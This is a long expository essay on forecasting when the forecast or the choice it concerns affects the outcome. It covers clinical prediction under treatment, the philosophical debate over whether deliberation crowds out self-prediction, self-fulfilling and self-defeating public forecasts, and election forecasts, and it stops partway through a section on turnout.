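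Fitting the model only to untreated patients would still give about 8%, because the patients who happened to go untreated differ from those for whom a doctor is now deciding. The mistake is common in intensive care. The same paper cites a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

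A model that leaves out treatment forecasts risk under current care. In the drought example, this would be 535 losses in 2,000 records, or about 0.27, which is neither the risk with the measure nor the risk without it. A model of deaths from pneumonia had this problem. It gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had usually treated them intensively. Sending them home based on that forecast would have removed the care that kept their risk low, so the model could have done harm even though it was accurate.

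The 2020 paper by van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues shows how much the choice of question matters. They studied 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis between 1997 and 2007, and followed them until 2015 at the latest. During that time 749 received a kidney transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The researchers predicted ten-year outcomes from age and type of dialysis. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, they found:

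| Question | Ten-year figure |
|---|---|
| How likely is death if nobody receives a transplant? | 59–62% |
| How likely is death under recent transplant practice? | 43% |
| How likely is death before a transplant? | 34% |
| How likely is survival without a transplant? | 5% |

Someone could describe any of the first three figures as the patient's risk of dying. The 34% is far below the risk without transplants because many patients who would otherwise have died on dialysis received a kidney first. The 43% is also below that risk because it includes the benefit of transplants that some patients will later receive.

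Only the top row is a prediction under an intervention, and it was the hardest to estimate. One method stopped following each patient at the transplant. Another kept the later records, estimated the effect of a transplant, and calculated the risk without it. The researchers ran each method with and without weights based on other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, which could have influenced who received a kidney. None of the four estimates corrects for unmeasured factors, so their narrow range is only limited reassurance. If surgeons chose patients who were fitter in some unrecorded way, those left on dialysis were frailer than average and all four estimates are too high. The researchers present the model as an illustration with only two predictors, and they give no uncertainty intervals.

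Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, worked out how to score such predictions against ordinary records. For a forecast of the risk without a transplant, they stop following a patient when she receives one. They then give extra weight to similar patients who are still waiting, so that those patients represent the whole group. This gives a Brier score and a calibration check for forecasts under a plan that only some patients followed. In simulations, the method recovered the true answer when its assumptions held. Comparing the forecasts only with the outcomes of patients who had followed the plan gave misleading results, and could make a good model look worse than one that gave everyone the average risk.

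They applied the method to 43,190 people on the waiting list for a liver in the United States, fitting models to 70% of the data and testing them on the rest. The outcome was death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The average predicted risk over three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted outcomes were close to both predictions, at 0.98 and 1.06 times the expected number. The model was much better at ranking patients by their risk without a transplant than with one. It gave the higher risk to the patient who had the outcome sooner in 75% of comparable pairs without a transplant, but in only 56% with one. Guessing would give 50%.

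This largely answers the claim that nobody can score an intervention probability, but the score depends on assumptions. If an unmeasured confounder distorts the forecast and the test in the same direction, the forecast will seem better than it is.

*Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) shows how adjustment can fail in practice. The study used records of 453,451 New Zealand patients, from the same cohort as PREDICT, to estimate the effect of starting blood-pressure drugs. Changing the relevant entries in the prediction model multiplied the predicted risk by 1.12 on average. Inverse probability weighting, which used the 110,250 patients with a follow-up visit within two years, gave 1.16. Published trials gave 0.73, a clear benefit. Lin and colleagues call an increase in risk implausible and attribute it to confounding that remained after adjustment. Chance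 may also have contributed, because the 95% interval for the weighted estimate, 0.69 to 1.62, included the trials' figure.

One practical remedy is to multiply a patient's predicted risk by the treatment effect measured in trials. For patients with untreated high blood pressure, this lowered the median predicted five-year risk from 3.9% to 2.9%. The method assumes that the trial results carry over to these patients. It also treats the original prediction as the risk without treatment, although some patients in the cohort started treatment later.

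### Why decision theorists disagree

These studies all assume that an intervention probability should guide the decision. Causal decision theorists agree, because they judge an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good an outcome they would expect if they learned they had chosen it, so they use conditional probabilities.

An evidentialist can defend the emergency measure by pointing out that the official knows which signs of drought she has seen. Once the official takes those signs into account, her decision gives her no further evidence about the weather, and the two kinds of probability agree. The theories differ only when a choice is still evidence about something that the chooser neither knows nor controls.

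Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, defends the causal view with a case in which two boxes contain equal amounts of money and you may take either. A reliable predictor put $100 in each if he expected you to take the left box, and $10 in each if he expected you to take the right. News that you took the left box is worth $100 and news that you took the right is worth $10, so an evidentialist must take the left. Gallow replies that your choice controls how much you expect to find, but not how much is there. An evidentialist would even pay $80 to take the left box, which a friend who could see $100 in both would consider a waste. The evidentialist can answer that people who take the left box usually leave with more money.

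Gallow is mainly interested in people with foreknowledge, meaning information that comes from the future events it concerns. Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and a $50 ticket pays $150 on heads. A reliable oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. In Gallow's view, the objective chance of heads is still 50% if you buy the ticket. A calculation based on that chance gives an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, yet you know that you would lose $50. He concludes that the probability of what would happen if you acted can differ from the objective chance given that you act. Buying a ticket doesn't affect the coin, so you should keep what you know about the coin fixed when you imagine buying one.

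Evidentialists would refuse the ticket too, so Gallow's distinction matters mainly for working out intervention probabilities. An official with a reliable report that this year's drought is severe should compare 0.40 with 0.60 rather than 0.225 with 0.35, which give half their weight to a mild year.

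## Whether people can forecast a choice they are still making

The observer in the publishing example reached his overall forecast by assigning probabilities to the manager's plans. It is less clear that the manager could have done the same while she was still choosing, and some philosophers think she couldn't. Their view, which Isaac Levi summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction", is that someone deciding whether to do A can't rationally assign a probability to doing A, or at least has no use for one.

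Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that making a choice interferes with predicting it. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. Suppose the writer is deciding whether to skip her Thursday dinner to work. Under the weak thesis, she can think it 70% likely that she will skip it, but under the strong thesis she can't give it any probability, even 50%.

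Both versions apply only to the choice she is making now. Her colleague can assign a probability to that choice, and Levi lets her forecast her own later choices as she would forecast someone else's.

The strong thesis also rules out some forecasts that don't seem to be about choices. The writer thought her chance of finishing the report was 90% if she cleared the week and 40% if she gave it an hour a day. If she also has an overall forecast of 65%, then anyone can work out how likely she thinks she is to clear the week. With E for finishing and A for clearing the week,

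P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)] = (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.5

If she can't have a probability for A while she decides, she can't have the 65% either, but she can still have the 90% and the 40%. Frank Ramsey, whose work in the 1920s founded the modern theory of credence, thought it obvious that one could have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p. So the dispute casts doubt only on the average over one's own plans, not on action-indexed forecasts.

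Some theories of choice are in doubt too. Richard Jeffrey's original version of evidential decision theory gave a probability to every proposition, including those about the chooser's own acts. Rabinowicz thinks a more cautious version could do without probabilities for those acts, since it needs only the probabilities of consequences given acts. He is less sure about Robert Aumann's work in game theory, which assumes that the players share prior probabilities for everyone's actions, including their own.

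### What a bet on one's own act measures

The best-known arguments for the strong thesis are about betting. Someone's betting rate for rain is the highest price she would pay for a bet on rain, divided by what the bet pays if it rains. This rate normally equals her credence that it will rain. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that this equality fails for bets on one's own acts.

Suppose going to the dinner is worth £4 more to the writer than an evening's work. Someone offers her bets that she will work. The first two bets below use figures from Rabinowicz. For comparison, the last column shows what someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain would do if the same bets were on rain.

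| Price | Prize | Price ÷ prize | Net gain if she works | Does the writer accept? | Would the rain bettor accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £15 | 0.67 | £5 | Yes | Yes |
| £4 | £6 | 0.67 | £2 | No | Yes |
| £95 | £100 | 0.95 | £5 | Yes | No |
| £1 | £4 | 0.25 | £3 | No | Yes |

The rain bettor accepts whenever the ratio is below 0.7. The writer accepts whenever the net gain is above £4, because a gain that large makes working the better way to spend the evening, and she can take the bet and then work. If her answers measured belief, her credence that she will work would have to be both at least 0.95 and at most 0.25. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for working, and therefore no credence that she will work.

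Rabinowicz points out that this assumes she is certain to work once she has taken the bet. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her friends will talk her into dinner anyway, the third bet has an expected return of 0.9 × £5 − 0.1 × £95 = −£5, and she should refuse it. But if she is certain she will work, she has given one of her options a probability of 1, which the weak thesis forbids. Spohn's defence of the strong thesis would then require denying the weak one, which he presumably didn't want to do.

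The argument doesn't require certainty. If the offer of the bet makes her more likely to work, her betting rate can't measure how likely she was to work before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this but worries that the same reasoning would stop her having credences about next month's choices, because a bet placed today would give her a motive next month. Imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it avoids this problem for next month's choices, but she has no time to forget a bet on a choice she is making now.

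He concludes that credence and betting are less tightly connected than Spohn and Levi assume. This seems right as far as it goes. Offering someone a bet on their own choice can change the credence the bet is meant to measure, but they could still have had a credence before the offer, just as a thimbleful of water has a temperature before a cold thermometer lowers it.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that might measure the credence without disturbing it. The writer agrees to a price for a £100 bet on her working without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell the bet, so she gains no new reason to work or not to work. If her credence is 0.6, a price of £60 gives her an expected return of zero whether she buys or sells, while a price of £70 would cost her £10 on average if she had to buy. A cautious person, who judges the deal by whichever side has the lower expected return, accepts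 only at £60. Rabinowicz admits that people are almost never completely ignorant of which side they will get, and that under Levi's rule for choosing in such conditions she would turn the arrangement down.

### Levi's correction and his argument

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) objected to how Rabinowicz had stated the view. He called Rabinowicz's weak thesis false, though only for a trivial reason. A person who is deliberating can be certain that she will take exactly one of her options, and that is already a prediction about her choice with probability 1. He also distinguished a probability of 0 from impossibility. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the probability that the proportion of heads does not settle at one half is 0, but this is still possible. Levi's own weak thesis is only that she must regard each option as a serious possibility.

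Levi's more important correction concerned Rabinowicz's statement that he and Spohn wanted to show that such betting rates lead to contradiction or incoherence. Levi replied that neither of them claimed this without further assumptions. The writer could coherently have credences about her options, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. As he understands it, the thesis is about what she should do with probabilities, not about whether she is able to have them.

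The same evening illustrates his argument if the bet instead pays £100 when she goes to the dinner, which she prefers anyway. At any price below £100, buying the bet and going is better for her than going without it. Her fair price is therefore £100, and her betting rate is 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will go. By the weak thesis, working is then no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every choice, so the principles of rational choice would never have an inferior option to rule out. Levi thinks they must sometimes rule something out, so he gives up the assumption that she had a credence about whether she would go.

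Rabinowicz objects that she may be willing to go to the dinner and take the bet together without being willing to take the bet on its own. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow lorry who is happy to swerve and accelerate together, but shouldn't accelerate unless he is sure he will swerve. Levi answers that going to the dinner with the bet is a single option, and someone who has an option can be sure of carrying it out if she chooses it. If she considers the bet on its own, with no control over whether she goes, she is no longer deliberating about the dinner.

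Neither seems to have refuted the other. Both accept that the price she would pay for a bet while deciding doesn't reveal a separate belief about what she will do, but they disagree about whether a credence that no ordinary bet can reveal is worth having.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) raises other objections to Levi's argument. Rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, and their evidence about themselves usually gives them some reason for doubt. Even someone who is certain of it may not yet have worked out which option is rational, and until she does, she may still choose an inferior one for all she knows. If Levi means an ideal reasoner who sees the best option at once, that reasoner has nothing to deliberate about. Hájek also thinks that an option is "available" if one is able to take it. A diner may be certain that he won't drink a shot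 of petrol, even though he is able to.

### Whether these credences have any use

Spohn's simpler argument was that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is, so the probabilities of acts play no part in the decision. He later told Rabinowicz that this argument is what makes the strong thesis so intuitive.

Rabinowicz replies that we needn't reject a person's probabilities for her own choices just because they play no part in choosing. If the writer believed on Monday, on good evidence, that she would probably skip the dinner, sitting down to decide doesn't undermine that evidence. He also thinks the probabilities could save her effort, since there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose.

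His other example is a decision that keeps changing. In the puzzle "Death in Damascus", a man must choose between two towns. Death is waiting in one of them and is good at predicting where people will go. The more the man leans towards one town, the more likely it is that Death is there, so he starts to lean towards the other, and the same thing happens again. This is difficult to describe without letting him have changing credences about his own choice. Spohn commented that this treats decision theory as an account of how people deliberate, and he considers it entirely inadequate for that purpose.

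The philosopher James Joyce went further and argued that deliberation requires prediction. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his case at length. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning, and he leaves an act's probability out when calculating its value. But he thinks such probabilities help explain how a decision causes an act. To see the act as under her control, the writer must believe that deciding to work will make her work. As working comes to look better to her than dinner, she grows more confident that she will decide to work, and when she is certain of it, she has decided.

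Ignoring evidence about the weather would be wishful thinking, but Joyce, following David Velleman, thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are different because they fulfil themselves. If a person decides to work because she is certain that she will, her certainty comes with its own evidence. Joyce infers that a person who is deliberating freely may ignore her earlier evidence about what she was likely to do.

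### Liu and Price's defence

Hájek raises several more objections to the strong thesis. Suppose someone is weighing job offers from two universities, and one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. It seems natural for her to think she is now more likely to accept that offer, even though she hasn't finished deciding. The thesis also implies that her credences about her choice vanish when she starts deliberating and reappear when she stops, and ordinary learning from evidence explains neither change. And it seems backwards that onlookers could forecast her choice while she could not, because she usually knows more about her own leanings than they do.

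Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, don't find the gaps alarming. (The title plays on Hájek's name for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) Real people take time to update their beliefs. A detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it isn't well described as 75% sure while still considering new evidence, just as an old-fashioned arrivals board shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. Deciding is a way of updating a belief about what one will do, so it can leave a similar gap.

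People might close gaps of this kind by thinking faster, but Liu and Price, drawing on Richard Moran, find a deeper reason in what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than inspect your beliefs. Similarly, if someone asks the writer whether she will skip the dinner while she is still making up her mind, she treats this as a question about what to do and answers it by considering whether to skip the dinner.

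Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The landlady can sensibly ask whether he wants toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. But if she also asks whether he expects to order it today, she is only repeating the first question. On this view, the guest has special knowledge of his own breakfast, but he gets it by deciding, so he can't use it before he has decided. Hájek would say that a slight leaning towards toast is already evidence of what he will order. Liu and Price allow for credences that come from earlier, tentative rounds of deciding, and exclude only forecasts that people base on evidence about themselves while making the choice.

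Liu and Price also think much of the dispute is about words. Suppose a phone in the guest's pocket predicts his order from his past breakfasts. If "agent" means the guest together with his phone, then the agent has a credence about the toast while he deliberates. If the guest remembers that yesterday he thought toast 70% likely, we can choose whether to call that memory a credence. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so for him forming an intention is making a prediction. Levi and Ramsey use "belief" only for states that are responsive to evidence. Liu and Price say that once we allow for these differences in usage, both sides agree that deciding takes precedence over predicting oneself from evidence.

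That settles the quarrel between Joyce and Levi better than it settles everything else. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, states the thesis as a claim about evidence: it isn't rational, while deliberating, to take into account evidence about what you are likely to do. This has practical consequences whatever we call a credence. Suppose the writer has gone to nine of the last ten dinners that she had decided to skip. The record isn't a reason to go on Thursday, and she would be making excuses if she treated it as one. But it does tell her on Monday how likely a decision to skip the dinner is to last until Thursday, and if she ignores it she will give her colleague a bad forecast. It may also be a reason to ring her host today. (Whether she can sincerely promise to stay at home in spite of the record is a further question.)

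Levi can accept all of this, because the forecaster is speaking on Monday about a choice she will not face until Thursday evening. Most forecasts people make of their own conduct are about later choices like this one. The strong thesis applies to far fewer cases, those in which someone wants a number for the choice the forecaster is making as she speaks.

### Forecasts revealed to the person they concern

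Nobody in this debate objects to the colleague forecasting the writer's choice, but telling her the forecast may make it wrong. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) discusses the extreme case, a box with a green light and a red one. Anyone can type in a prediction of which light will flash, and the box then flashes the other one.

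This counterpredictive device is easy to build and completely deterministic, but a forecaster who has to type his prediction into it will always be wrong, however much he knows about the past and however fast his computer is. His prediction helps cause the flash, so he would need to know what he was going to predict before he could predict it. Giving a probability may not help him either. We could build the box to flash green whenever the stated chance of green is below 50%, and red otherwise. A forecast of 30% would then guarantee green, and one of 80% would guarantee red.

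If he writes his prediction down and keeps it in his pocket while someone else types one into the box, he can be right every time. The limit therefore applies to forecasts that reach the thing they predict, and it doesn't show that the box is unpredictable. Ismael's paper mostly explains why this doesn't contradict determinism. She argues that past events fix a future one only if they include everything that could affect it, and that nothing inside the universe could ever know it had the complete list.

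People can behave like the box. If the colleague tells the writer that she is 90% likely to go to the dinner, she may stay at home to annoy him. Most people aren't so contrary, and some will do what others expect of them, so plenty of revealed forecasts come true. The box shows only that no amount of knowledge can guarantee that a revealed forecast will come true.

A person who forecasts her own choice can't hide the forecast from herself. According to Ismael, this is why people can't settle their beliefs about what they will choose until they have chosen. She also points out an advantage, which is that a person who answers "What will I decide?" by deciding can't get it wrong. Similarly, if someone asks a computer "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct.

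Her advice, roughly, is to decide first and then forecast, allowing for how reliably one follows through. Someone who decides to raise her hand in one second can be almost sure that she will, but if she decides to exercise more this month, she should be less confident.

### Experiments on predicting one's own behaviour

Psychologists have studied a related question, whether asking people to predict their behaviour changes it. In 1980 Steven Sherman published three experiments on this. In the best known, a caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 48% said they would. When someone rang a few days later to make the actual request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of a group who had made no prediction.

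The other two experiments used less appealing requests, such as singing the national anthem down the telephone. People predicted that they would refuse more often than the comparison group did, and when the request came, they did refuse more often. Sherman called such errors of prediction "self-erasing". In the charity experiment, 48% predicted that they would agree and 31% later did, so the predictions look only somewhat optimistic when checked against what the same people did. They look far too optimistic when checked against the comparison group, where 4% agreed without being asked for a prediction.

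Researchers now call this the question-behaviour effect, and in later studies it has usually been much smaller than Sherman's jump from 4% to 31%. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise a behaviour from 50% of people to about 60%. Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) looked only at randomised trials on health-related behaviour and found an effect of 0.09 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.13), which would raise 50% to about 54%. They also found signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so even 0.09 may be too high.

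The effect is probably real but small, and it shows that forecasting one's own act can change the act even when nobody has bet on the outcome. This makes the answers harder to use as measurements. A charity that wants to know how many people would volunteer without prompting needs a group it hasn't asked to predict anything.

The experiments don't show whether deliberation crowds out prediction. The residents of Bloomington were talking about a request that might come later, and Levi accepts that people can forecast their later choices. The experimenters recorded only what each resident answered and what she did afterwards, so we can't tell whether a resident who said yes was estimating how she would react or making up her mind on the spot. Joyce would count the second as a prediction too, while Levi would call it a decision. Even finding that she had a credence about her choice while making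 it wouldn't settle the dispute, because Levi concedes that people can have such credences. He denies that they help people decide, and the number of volunteers can't show whether he is right.

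## When announcing a forecast changes the outcome

In Sherman's experiments, people behaved differently after forecasting their own behaviour. A published forecast can change the behaviour of thousands of people who had no part in making it, so the forecaster has to anticipate how they will react.

A response function describes how the outcome depends on the announcement. Oesterheld and colleagues write it as f, where f(p) is the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. For rain, f is flat because the chance stays the same, say 0.7, whatever the forecaster announces. For a traffic jam, f falls as p rises, because warnings send drivers onto other roads, while for a bank run f rises with p. A forecast p is still accurate after people react to it if f(p) = p, and any such p is called a fixed point. On a graph of f(p) against p, the fixed points lie where f meets the diagonal.

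Ismael's counterpredictive box has no fixed point. If p is the stated chance of green, the chance after the announcement, f(p), is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so f(p) never equals p. The 1954 papers by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon explain why it is usually easier to make forecasts for ordinary audiences.

### Why a continuous response leaves an accurate forecast

Both 1954 papers rely on a result in topology, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, f stays between 0 and 1, so its graph starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1. If f has no jumps, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to several numbers forecast at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

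Grunberg and Modigliani's own model described a market price. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises it as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and p is the price that follows. If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P* satisfies R(P*) = P*, so the price that follows matches the forecast.

Suppose onion growers plant more when they expect a high price, so that the price per tonne is £150 minus half of what they expected. Without a published forecast, they expect last year's price of £120, and the price will be £90. An economist who keeps her forecast private should therefore predict £90. If she publishes that forecast and everyone believes her, the growers plant less and the price rises to £105. For her published forecast to be correct when everyone believes it, it must be £100, since 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 100.

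That figure depends on how far the growers trust her. If they expect a price halfway between her forecast and last year's, publishing £100 leads to £95, and the correct forecast is £96. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in forecasting social events are the same whether the forecast is public or private. Palacio-Vera objects that the public forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe her, so she may never find the correct forecast even if it exists.

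The existence result has limits too. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied economies with many markets and uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most cases where predictions defeat themselves, at least one correct prediction exists. Both can be right, since a correct prediction may be missing in some economies and still exist in most cases.

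Continuity is a reasonable assumption for a large crowd because people react at different thresholds. If one depositor withdraws her money when she reads that the chance of a run is 20%, and another waits for 35%, a small change in the forecast affects only a few depositors. Continuity is less reasonable when one official acts at a fixed cut-off. Even then, f may be continuous if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the cut-off is, because Oesterheld and colleagues define f by what she believes will happen.

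### Three accurate forecasts of the same bank run

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. In the example of the newspaper that predicts a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that the probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a forecast of any of these values is accurate. If the newspaper announces 10%, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the chance of a run is 10%. If it announces 90%, enough depositors hurry to the bank to make the chance 90%. Any other forecast is wrong. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to a chance of about 25%, and a forecast of 70% leads to about 72%.

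The newspaper might try to correct its errors by experience. Suppose it covers many similar banks, and each month it publishes the rate at which runs followed the previous month's forecast. Starting just below or just above 0.6, it would publish:

| Number of updates | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

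Both sequences move away from 0.6. Near a fixed point, each update multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f there. The slope at 0.6 is 1.225, so an error grows by more than a fifth each month. The slopes at 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.40 and 0.64, so errors near those values shrink. The newspaper could keep publishing 60% only if it hit that figure exactly.

Two newspapers that started at 0.59 and 0.61 would therefore end up at 10% and 90%, and both would have excellent records. Accuracy can't tell us which forecast to prefer. Depositors would much rather read 10%, but that is a judgement about bank runs and has nothing to do with the quality of the forecast. (Which of the three a forecaster would choose if someone paid her for accuracy depends on the payment rule.)

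There can be several fixed points only if f rises steeply enough somewhere. If a change in the forecast always changes the outcome by at most a fixed fraction of that amount, such as nine tenths, there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating leads to it. A continuous f that falls throughout also has exactly one, since a falling curve can cross the diagonal only once, but repeated updating may not lead to it. For example, if the onion price were £250 minus one and a half times what growers expected, £100 would still be the only correct forecast. An economist who started by forecasting £90 would see a price of £115, publish that, see £77.50, and miss by more each year.

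Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", such as depositors in a bank run, and people who do the opposite "hermits", such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share of them are hermits, an accurate public forecast is possible whenever an accurate private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, an accurate public forecast is possible even when a private one isn't, because the announcement settles what people expect. When everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's main obstacle is therefore getting people to believe her.

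### When no single number is accurate

*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example with no fixed point, meaning that no forecast is correct once announced. The chance of a bad outcome, such as a surge in infections, is 0.8 if officials do nothing and 0.25 if they intervene, and they intervene whenever the forecast is above 0.5. Any forecast above 0.5 is therefore too high, because the intervention lowers the risk to 0.25, and any forecast of 0.5 or less is too low, because the risk stays at 0.8. The forecaster's error is smallest, at about 25 percentage points, when she announces slightly more than 0.5.

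A less abrupt policy would give her an accurate forecast, though not a very informative one. Suppose that the officials' chance of intervening rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 40% to certainty at 60%. A forecast of about 51% is then correct, because it gives them a 53% chance of intervening, and

0.47 × 0.80 + 0.53 × 0.25 ≈ 0.51

The risk is 80% if the officials do nothing and 25% if they intervene, so a forecast of 51% doesn't match the risk once they have decided. The officials can't learn from that forecast whether intervening would help.

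Boeken's remedy is to make a separate forecast for each possible decision. The manager could give her director forecasts of 0.8 without the intervention and 0.25 with it, and both would stay correct whatever the officials decide.

This works because the forecast affects infections only through the intervention. In the paper on conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues state the condition in terms of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The action A separates the forecast F from the outcome Y if, once we know A, nothing in the graph allows F to carry further information about Y. In that case,

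P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

so the forecaster's target stays still when she speaks. Their Theorem 1 says that separation is both sufficient and necessary if we know only the graph. With separation, every causal model that fits the graph has a correct conditional forecast. Without it, at least one such model has none. Others may still have one, as the bank run does without any conditioning at all.

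A forecast that frightens the public as well as the officials can break the condition. Suppose people read the figure for the intervention branch. If it is above 0.3, enough of them voluntarily stay home to reduce the risk to 0.25. If it is 0.3 or lower, they relax and the risk is 0.4. No figure for that branch can then be correct, for the same reason as before. Panic could also raise the risk, for example if people fled the city and carried the infection with them.

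The forecaster can fix this by adding the public's reaction to the index and giving separate figures for a calm and a frightened public under each policy. The theorem allows this because A can be a set of variables. But she then has to think of every way her announcement could affect the outcome.

The condition also fails when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. In the drought example, counties that adopted the emergency measure had heavy losses in 36.1% of years, largely because officials adopted it mostly in severe droughts. If an alarming forecast persuades every county to adopt it, counties also use it in mild years, and the figure drops to 22.5%. The conditional probability therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast affects losses only through the measure. The forecaster can avoid this by also breaking down her figures by drought severity, or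 by reporting the intervention probability, which is 22.5% whatever she announces.

### Warnings of catastrophe

In their forecasting course notes, *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, Shah and Steinhardt imagine a market on whether thieves will steal a famous diamond. Someone who knows of a plot could buy contracts that pay if the theft happens. But buying them pushes up the price, which may alert the guards. If the guards then stop the theft, the contracts are worthless.

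The Substack post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* makes a similar argument about climate change, pandemics, natural disasters and dangerous technologies. Governments respond to forecasts of disaster by building dikes or cutting emissions, which makes the disaster less likely. The post suggests that this may explain why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. They may leave the response they hope to provoke out of their public forecasts, because including it could weaken that response. The post doesn't test this guess about their motives.

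A simple response function shows why exaggeration is tempting. Suppose that a city has a 60% chance of a disastrous flood if nobody warns it, and that every 10 points of announced risk prompt enough preparation to lower the chance by 5 points:

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

The only accurate forecast is 40%. If the forecaster announces a 60% chance of a flood, the chance falls to 30%, and if she says the flood is certain, it falls to 10%. She can therefore do more good by overstating the risk than by forecasting it accurately. This advantage may not last, because residents who have prepared for several supposedly certain floods that never came will probably take less notice of the next warning.

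"Sleepwalk bias" is Stefan Schubert's name for the tendency to underestimate how much societies will do to avoid a disaster. Someone with this bias treats a current-plan forecast as an overall forecast. If the flood forecaster says "60%" because that is the risk with no preparation, she has made no mistake about the river, but anyone who bets on her figure will probably lose.

The historical record makes it hard to tell how common this bias is. When a forecast disaster fails to happen, the forecaster may have overlooked how people would respond, issued a warning that led people to prevent it, or been wrong about the danger from the start. Lists of famous false alarms don't distinguish these cases, and they leave out warnings that people ignored and that came true. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of old forecasts, with some record of what each forecaster assumed people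 would do.

The post recommends conditional forecasts, which let a scientist warn of disaster if nobody responds and also say how much a response would help. For the flood, she could give 60% with no preparation and 10% with the fullest preparation. She then doesn't have to choose between being accurate and raising alarm, although a table may alarm people less than a bare 60%. The post also suggests that forecasters disagree about catastrophic risks from AI partly because they assume different responses from companies and governments.

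A commenter on the post agrees about conditional forecasts but denies that self-defeating predictions are usually paradoxical. If the amount of money a start-up raises depends continuously on the forecast of that amount, then some forecast will come true. The commenter adds that the same holds for probabilities and for any number of quantities at once. The exceptions are forecasts that must name a single winner and cases such as a friend who deliberately runs a half marathon in a different time from the one you predicted.

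The commenter is right that a forecast can be accurate even when announcing it changes the outcome, and the flood forecast of 40% is an example. But the city may care more about the flood than about the forecaster's accuracy, and it can't learn from the 40% figure how much its preparations achieve. The better reason to make conditional forecasts of catastrophe is that they help people decide what to do, and this reason would still apply if every response function were continuous.

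### Election forecasts and turnout

These examples all assume a response function. Measuring a real one is much harder, because the things that change a forecast usually also affect the outcome. Researchers have studied election forecasts closely, partly because many gave Hillary Clinton a better than 90% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election.

In the standard model of voting, a person votes if PB + D > C, where P is the chance of casting the decisive vote, B is the benefit if her side wins, D is her sense of duty and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled lowers her estimate of P. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues that this can matter even in a large electorate. P shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but if she cares about the whole country, B grows with the number of people affected, so PB stays roughly the same.

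The form of the forecast also matters. A poll might put a candidate at 52% with a standard error of 2 points, which newspapers used to call a dead heat. The same poll implies that she has an 84% chance of being ahead.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied how people interpret these two kinds of figure. They showed 4,151 Americans a forecast of an imaginary Senate race between a candidate who shared their views and one who didn't. Some saw the expected vote share, some the probability of winning, and some both. The researchers calculated the figures from the same simulated polls, so that a 55% share corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. At that level, the average answers were:

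| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

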